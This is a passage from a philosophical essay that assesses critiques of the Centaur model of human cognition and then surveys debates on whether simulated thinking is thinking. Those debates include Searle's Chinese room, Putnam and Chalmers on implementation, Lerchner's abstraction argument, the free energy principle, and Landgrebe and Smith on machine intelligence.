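Several groups then looked for other explanations of Centaur's scores. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could beat the specialised models even when the text didn't describe any task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models once they removed the record of earlier choices. They conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices.

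Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with a command to always output the letter J. In one of the tasks, participants decided which trees to plant in two gardens and pressed J to reject a tree.

With no instructions, or with the order to output J, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models in all four tasks. With only the choices left, it beat them in two of the four. It always scored best with the original text, so it made some use of the instructions. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't really understand the tasks.

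The order to output J is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The text after the order still described the trees, the points and the choices of a participant who had never received the order, so a good predictor of that participant should ignore it. The version with only the choices is stronger evidence, because nobody could work out from a string of letters that the task was about trees.

A person's previous choice can reveal a lot about their next one. Suppose people repeat their previous choice 80% of the time, for whatever reason. A predictor that uses only this pattern will score 0.50 (lower is better), compared with the specialised models' average of 0.56 across the experiments in Psych-101. But if it played by itself, it would press one key about five times in a row and then switch to the other, regardless of which one was winning.

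Centaur shows a similar gap in some tasks. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested it on reversal learning, in which one option pays better until, without warning, the other does. Centaur predicted choices about as well as a specialised model but behaved very differently when it played the task itself. The same study used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. Participants must work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes from time to time. A specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. When Centaur took the test itself, it kept using old rules after the rule changed, and abandoned correct ones, much more often than people do. Its human-like play in the slot-machine task therefore doesn't carry over to every task.

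O'Grady (2025), in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, reports tests of Centaur by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, who had criticised Bayesian models in 2012. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and it could be prompted to give reaction times of one millisecond, which is impossible for a person. Psych-101 includes a test of memory for digits, so Centaur was trained on people's answers to it. It had apparently learned to predict those answers on lists of ordinary length without acquiring the limit that causes people's mistakes. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) sensibly concludes that anyone who evaluates a fine-tuned model in psychology experiments needs to examine its training data carefully.

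### Whether prediction explains anything

Some critics would object to Centaur even if it passed all these tests. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms of human thought. *Centaur: A model without a theory* similarly argues that predicting behaviour successfully isn't the same as explaining it. Bowers compares Centaur and the mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which can show the same time although they work differently.

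Binz and colleagues describe a model that predicts behaviour in any field as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, and don't claim to have the theory already. Their best answer to the critics is a case study of how Centaur could help to find such a theory. In an earlier experiment, people had chosen between two products after seeing which of four experts, some more reliable than others, recommended each one. Given the data, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 suggested that people pick the product with more recommendations and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert.

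This rule fitted people's choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but not as well as Centaur did. The researchers therefore looked at choices that Centaur had predicted but the rule had not. In all of them, people had chosen a product with fewer recommendations because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the original rule scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the new rule 71.7. Anyone can also read the new rule and see how it describes people's choices.

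Here researchers used Centaur to find where an explanation was wrong, then supplied a better one themselves. This use requires only that Centaur predict well, not that it work like a mind. It would be less reliable in tasks where Centaur predicts better than the theory because it uses the order of people's choices, since the gap between their predictions might then have little to do with the task.

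### Evidence of a shared mechanism

Testing whether a model works as people do requires situations in which different mechanisms would give different results. In 1966, the psychologist Saul Sternberg designed an experiment that did this for short-term memory. He gave people between one and six digits to remember, then showed them a digit and asked whether it was on the list. Almost all the answers were correct, so the answers alone were very weak evidence of how people reached them.

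Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to the response time, whether the answer was yes or no. If people checked the digits one at a time and stopped when they found a match, they would on average check about half the list before a "yes", so the time for "yes" should have risen about half as fast as the time for "no". Sternberg concluded that people check the whole list every time. But James Townsend later showed that a system that checks all the digits at once, and slows down as the list gets longer, can produce the same times. The response times therefore ruled out a one-at-a-time search that stops at a match, but did not establish which other algorithm people use.

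Matching people's errors and response times in more detail would rule out more possibilities, especially if the researchers fixed the model before testing it on new tasks. For example, a model of people's memory for digits should begin to fail at about seven digits and make the same kinds of mistake as people, such as swapping neighbouring digits.

Changing the mechanism would provide stronger evidence. If people keep digits in a few temporary stores, a second task that occupies two of the stores should reduce how many digits they can remember, and disabling two stores in the model should have the same effect. Researchers can make similar comparisons by giving people drugs, stimulating the brain magnetically, or studying patients who have had strokes. The two networks that drew the same picture of a skull would have failed such a test, because they responded so differently to changes in their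 weights.

Binz and colleagues also used brain scans of 94 people doing a version of the spaceship task with either the magic-carpet story or an abstract one. Centaur's internal activity predicted their brain activity better than Llama's did. This suggests that training on human choices made some of the information inside the model more like the information in people's brains. The model and people may still use that information differently, and nobody altered either one to find out.

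Whether two systems share a mechanism also depends on the level of explanation. A silicon model could use the same algorithm as a person without sharing any of the brain's physical parts, just as two cash registers built from different parts can add numbers in the same way. The philosopher John Searle denied, however, that running the right program would be enough to make a machine think.

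## Whether a simulation of thinking is thinking

People easily confuse two questions about a model of the mind: whether it accurately describes its target, the real thing it represents, and whether running it produces another case of the target, which philosophers call *instantiating* the target. A weather program may forecast a storm to the hour without producing any rain. A program written to imitate Magnus Carlsen might predict his moves badly, but it would still be playing chess. So even if Centaur had predicted people's choices perfectly, that would not have shown that it thinks.

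In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle remarked that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched. But a phone simulating a mechanical adding machine does add. If you enter 17 and 25, its answer of 42 is as good as the machine's. A storm needs water and moving air, whereas addition needs only the right relation between inputs and output. So a simulation of something is a real instance of it if the thing consists entirely of relations that the simulation preserves. Functionalists think the mind is like addition in this respect. Computational functionalists hold that anything running the right computation has a mind, whatever it is made of.

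"Thinking" covers several things, and a simulation may have some of them but not others. Intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense is an ability to achieve goals. Simulating it is much more like simulating addition, which produces real sums, than like simulating a storm, which produces no real rain. If a simulated engineer designs a bridge and the bridge stands up, the design is as good as a human engineer's. A simulated squirrel gathers no real nuts, but it could if its program controlled a robot's arms. Consciousness means having experiences, such as pain or the taste of coffee, and has no agreed definition in terms of what a system can do. Searle's Chinese room argument is about understanding, which seems to involve both ability and experience.

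### The Chinese room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to match the characters by shape and choose which ones to pass back. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, but he has no idea what they mean. A computer running these rules as a program would do nothing more than he does. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because rules about the shapes of symbols don't supply their meanings.

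According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that includes the rules and the boxes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that the man must have any ability that a system inside him has. Suppose the rules he memorised were for playing chess, with the moves written as numbers, and nobody told him it was a game. If you asked him in English whether he could play chess, he would say no, yet he might beat a grandmaster by writing down the numbers the rules produced. He might also tell you in English that his favourite food is stew and then, by following memorised rules, write in Chinese that it is dumplings. A defender of the systems reply can say that one brain holds two sets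 of beliefs, as one computer can run two programs.

Searle never denied that the room could *behave* as if it understood, and the chess example shows only an ability. But his own evidence is also limited, because the man can report only what he himself is aware of, not whether the larger system is aware of anything else.

The story also understates how much work the man would have to do. A language model with 70 billion weights does roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions to produce one word or part of a word. At one step per second, the man would need about 4,400 years. Searle could reasonably answer that working faster wouldn't teach the man Chinese. But the argument relies on our sense that nothing in the room understands, and we get that sense by picturing a man with a few boxes of cards.

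Proponents of the robot reply accept that a sealed room understands nothing, and propose putting the program in a robot with cameras and limbs, so that real objects cause some of its symbols. Bishop and Nasuto endorse Searle's response in *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026). Searle pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that cognition is more than manipulating symbols. He also imagined the man from the room inside the robot. Some of the symbols now come from a camera and others move the legs, but the man doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

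The concession does damage the claim that a program *alone* is enough, but it leaves open whether a machine that runs a program and interacts with the world could understand. If a symbol appears only when a hamburger is in view, and makes the robot reach for it, we have some reason to say that the symbol refers to hamburgers. The man's ignorance of what the symbol refers to is no more decisive than his ignorance of chess.

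Searle accepted that machines can think, because he regarded the brain as a machine. He held that any other machine would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's to think, but he didn't identify those powers, so his argument gives no test for which other machines have them.

### Whether a rock can run any program

Searle assumed that the man in the room was running a particular program. Hilary Putnam, who helped found functionalism in the 1960s, later argued that there may be no fact about which program the man is running. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), he claimed that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

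Suppose a rock warms in the morning sun. We can label its temperatures in any way we like.

| Minute | Temperature | Read as a flashing light | Read as a sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0° | on | first number is 2 |
| 1 | 10.1° | off | second number is 3 |
| 2 | 10.2° | on | total is 5 |

If the rock never returns to exactly the same state, we can extend these labels to any sequence of steps. If having a mind only means running the right automaton, the rock would then have every kind of mind. Putnam's theorem covers automata without inputs or outputs. If a program has inputs and outputs, an object must at least give the right outputs, but Putnam argued that we could then credit it with any internal program that would produce them.

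David Chalmers replied in 1996, in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, that a real implementation must also behave correctly in circumstances that don't arise. A calculator that adds 2 and 3 would have given 6 if you had entered 2 and 4, and it must give the right sum for all 100 pairs of single digits. The labels on the rock fail this requirement because they cover only what happened on one morning.

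Chalmers noticed that this requirement is not strict enough. Suppose an object has a reliable clock and a dial with 100 settings, and each setting leads to a different later state. We can label one setting "2 and 4" and the state it leads to "6", and do the same for the other 99. The object *would* then reach the right label from any setting, but we had to work out all 100 sums ourselves to write the labels.

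He therefore required separate parts of the object to hold separate parts of the computation. A calculator stores the two numbers in different places. If you change the second from 3 to 4 and leave the first alone, the total rises by 1. The dial has no part that stands for the second number. This requirement excludes the rock and the dial but still lets very different machines run the same program.

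The requirement suits abilities better than experiences. Suppose you remove every circuit that a calculator doesn't use when it adds 2 and 3. It still goes through the same steps for that sum, but it can't do any others, so we would naturally say that it can no longer add. If a mind ran on similar circuits, the requirement would imply that removing the idle ones ends an experience without changing anything that happened during it. The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised this problem in 1989. Functionalists must either accept this odd result or find another way to exclude the rock.

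### Lerchner's mapmaker

*The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) argues that computation depends on a conscious interpreter and so can't produce consciousness. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, but *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that he is not speaking for the company.

A computer's voltages vary continuously. Lerchner says they count as computation only if someone treats a range of voltages as the same symbol, such as "1". A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical change, but it makes no difference to the computation if both count as the same symbol. He grants that a transistor settles into stable voltages without help, but says that only a "mapmaker" with concepts can assign those voltages to a finite set of symbols, a step he calls alphabetisation. He also holds that concepts come from experience, as when a person forms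 the concept of red by seeing red things. He concludes that physics comes first, then consciousness, then concepts, and only then computation, and that functionalists reverse this order when they try to get consciousness from computation.

His main example is a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. One person could read the series as a melody, another as the same melody backwards, and a third as share prices. Nothing in the voltages makes one reading correct. (Bennett's "computational dualism" also denies that a program does anything apart from its interpreter, but Lerchner's interpreter has to be conscious.)

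Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept that labels depend on an observer but deny that a device's organisation does. An engineer can call a high voltage "1", "0" or "true" without changing which gate it opens. In the melody example, changing the third voltage has the same effect on later ones whether an observer interprets the series as music or prices. A single series is ambiguous, but a computer's organisation also determines how it would respond to inputs it never receives, as Chalmers required.

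Ma and Kanai argue that if consciousness is computational, it must depend on a structure that stays the same however it is labelled and that can be detected by intervening on the system's parts. They present these as minimum conditions, which don't identify the structures that matter. A system that looks up every answer in a table could give the same answers as a brain while having a completely different internal organisation.

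Bishop and Nasuto, who side with Lerchner, object that accounts of this kind still require someone to choose which states to distinguish and where the system ends. Ma and Kanai grant that any scientific description requires such choices. But a cardiologist also has to decide where the heart ends and an artery begins, and blood circulated before anyone made that decision. Lerchner's argument succeeds against the view that labels could create a mind, but it doesn't rule out the view that the physical organisation they describe could.

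Lerchner also argues that a symbol's meaning has no effect on what a computer does. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and it would do so whatever the symbol meant. If the program represents pain, the pain doesn't affect what the computer does. But a neuron also fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. Lerchner would answer that in a living body the experience is physically made of the body's processes, so it shares their effects. A functionalist can likewise say that experience is made of a chip's organisation and shares its effects. To choose between them, we would need to know what experience is made of, but Lerchner says his argument doesn't need a complete theory of consciousness.

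Lerchner's biological examples raise a better problem. A simulation of photosynthesis makes no sugar, and a mechanical heart pumps blood without releasing the hormones that a real heart does. Chalmers had imagined replacing a person's neurons one by one with chips that respond to signals in the same way, and thought it implausible that the person's experience would gradually fade. Lerchner objects that chips which copy only the electrical signals would leave out the neurons' metabolism and chemistry. He is right that "the same function" depends on which functions we list, but engineers could add the missing ones, making a mechanical heart that also released hormones and chips that responded to them. The dispute would then be about which properties of neurons matter for experience, which can't be settled by analysing the word "computation".

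Lerchner accepts that machines could be intelligent, and he expects artificial general intelligence to be a highly capable tool that feels nothing. He allows that an artificial system could be conscious if it had the right physical processes. So he treats intelligence as something a simulation can really have, while consciousness depends on the physical process being simulated.

### The free energy principle

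A similar dispute concerns the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed since the mid-2000s. It applies to things that stay distinct from their surroundings for some time, such as cells and animals. We can describe them as if their internal states were guesses about what causes their sensations, and as if they changed their guesses and behaviour to keep a quantity called variational free energy low. This quantity is never smaller than surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability of a sensation. Suppose a lizard has a 40% chance of being in the sun and feeling warm, and a 10% chance of being in the shade and feeling warm. Feeling warm has a probability of 50% and a surprise of 0.69. If the lizard feels warm and its guess is 50% sun and 50% shade, the free energy is 0.92. If it shifts to the correct Bayesian guess of 80% sun, the free energy falls to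 0.69, the minimum for that sensation. To lower the free energy further, the lizard has to change what it senses, for example by moving.

The principle describes staying alive as an optimisation problem, and critics have asked whether its supporters mistake this description for something inside the animal. Van Es (2020), in *Living models or life modelled?*, argued for treating these models as tools that scientists use, rather than as something organisms use themselves.

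In *The math is not the territory*, Andrews (2021) thinks the free energy principle is a mathematical structure with no empirical content of its own, and doesn't see this as a flaw. A scientific model combines such a structure with an interpretation that relates it to the world. For example, Alfred Lotka proposed some equations for chemical reactions in 1910, and in 1926 Vito Volterra used the same equations to explain why predatory fish in the Adriatic had multiplied when fishing almost stopped during the First World War. The equations could be true or false of fish only once someone had decided which symbol stood for the number of predators. Researchers have used the free energy principle in models of neurons, embryos and societies, and each of those models needs its own evidence.

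On this view the principle can't explain why animals perceive or act. If a researcher models an animal as having a suitable boundary and a stable pattern of behaviour, it follows mathematically that the animal can be described as making guesses, whatever its brain is like. Andrews also warns that the word "energy" misleads people, because variational free energy is a statistical quantity, not the free energy of physics.

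Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, respond to van Es and other critics. They cite Andrews to support their view that nobody can falsify the principle itself. They answer the charge of confusing map and territory by saying that the principle describes the part of the territory that "behaves as if it were a map". The lizard's internal states vary with the sun and shade outside, so a scientist can represent them as a model without confusing map and territory. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) repeats the defence and calls the principle a map of any map that a physical system could hold.

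This answers the accusation of a simple mix-up well, since someone can draw a map shop without confusing the drawing with the maps. But "as if" is a weak claim. The mercury in a thermometer also varies with the temperature, so we could describe it as if it were guessing. A researcher would have to test a specific model of a lizard's neurons to show that its brain really calculates probabilities.

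The same charge comes up in debates about whether brains compute. *The Idealized Mind* (2025) accuses the philosopher Frances Egan of confusing a computational model with its target. She denies it, according to *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*.

### What simplification leaves out

In *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta examines how neuroscientists simplify the brain, both in the laboratory and in their equations. *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted* (Burnston, 2024) calls the book a landmark in the philosophy of neuroscience. In the laboratory, neuroscientists may keep an animal still, show it the same pattern many times and average the responses. If a neuron fires 2, 9 and 4 times on three showings, the average is 5, and a model that predicts 5 fits the average perfectly even though the neuron never fired 5 times.

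One of Chirimuuta's historical cases is the reflex, which Charles Sherrington used in the early twentieth century to explain much of the nervous system. He admitted that the simple reflex was a convenient fiction, because no part of the nervous system works in isolation. Chirimuuta treats the comparison between brains and computers similarly, as a useful simplification that people shouldn't take literally. Scientists leave out metabolism, chemistry and the brain's constant change because they need models they can handle, so the success of those models doesn't prove that a mind could do without these things.

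This undermines a common argument for computational functionalism, that computation must be what matters because computational models of the brain work well, but it gives no reason to think that metabolism matters. Theories of flight leave out feathers, and engineers showed that feathers aren't necessary by building aeroplanes that fly without them. They can test an artificial system's intelligence in the same way, but there is no agreed test for consciousness.

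### Building without a model

Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, claim that the limits of mathematical models also limit what engineers can build. They adopt a low standard for intelligence from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, which requires a machine to be able to move around in a changing environment and sense enough of it to maintain itself and reproduce. Ants meet this standard, but Landgrebe and Smith argue that no machine can unless mathematics and physics change fundamentally.

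They divide the world into logic systems and complex systems. A steam engine is a logic system because a fixed list of variables describes it, its long-run behaviour is regular, and it works in much the same way wherever it is. People, animals, traffic and conversations are complex systems. Such systems can gain new variables, as when a child learns to swim. They may never settle into a regular pattern, and a change of context can alter how their parts interact. An engineer who wants to build an agent for such a world must first model how the agent will interact with it, they argue, and no adequate model exists. They add that training on data won't help either, because past data from a complex system never properly represent its future.

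Trained networks seem to be an obvious counterexample, because their developers don't start with a model of the behaviour they want. Landgrebe and Smith reply that every network is an algorithm, so it always has a mathematical description. For OpenAI's GPT-3, this description had 175 billion numbers. But a complete description of a network's arithmetic isn't a model of how it will behave in a conversation. Developers usually have to run the network to find that out, and they had no mathematical theory of conversation when they trained it.

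Developers can build a system without a model of its behaviour if they have a score and a method of improving that score. Bakers similarly raised bread with yeast for thousands of years without knowing that yeast was alive. They needed only to tell good dough from bad and keep some of the good dough for the next batch.

Landgrebe and Smith could still be right that the training data are never good enough. They rely on the idea of an ergodic process, in which one sufficiently long history has the same statistics as all the possible histories together. They hold that a process without this property has no laws that anyone could learn by observing it.

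A simple game shows that probabilities can be calculated even when a process isn't ergodic. An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. You draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. Some urns end up mostly red and others mostly blue, so the process isn't ergodic, because one urn's history doesn't show what other urns will do. Yet anyone who counts the balls can calculate the exact probability of drawing each colour next. If you have drawn red six times and blue twice, the urn holds seven red balls and three blue ones, and the chance of red is 70%. Traffic and conversation are far harder to predict than an urn, but showing that they aren't ergodic doesn't show that a machine can't learn to cope with them.

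A machine may not need to predict a complex system. For example, a ship's autopilot measures how far the ship has turned off course and moves the rudder to correct it, even though it can't forecast each wave.

Landgrebe and Smith made predictions that we can now check. They said that machines couldn't learn to hold real conversations from recorded ones. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted with both a person and a program for five minutes, and picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a persona. This is strong evidence about short conversations, though Landgrebe and Smith also doubted that a machine could sustain a longer spontaneous conversation. They gave dense traffic in San Francisco as a case where no adequate training data could exist. Waymo has offered driverless taxi rides to the public there since 2024, although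 its cars use detailed maps and can get advice from human staff. Landgrebe and Smith also said that trained systems don't generalise to cases that are rare or absent in their training data, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's results on games without instructions.

Their claim is partly right. No robot maintains itself and reproduces in the wild as ants do, and developers who have no model of a system's behaviour may not know where it will fail until it does.

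Developers can train a system to be intelligent without a theory of intelligence because they can score what it does. They have no such score for consciousness, so they can't deliberately train a system to have it or to lack it. If computational functionalists are right, developers could create a conscious system without intending to or noticing. If Lerchner is right, no amount of training could make a program conscious, even if it learned to talk convincingly about having feelings.
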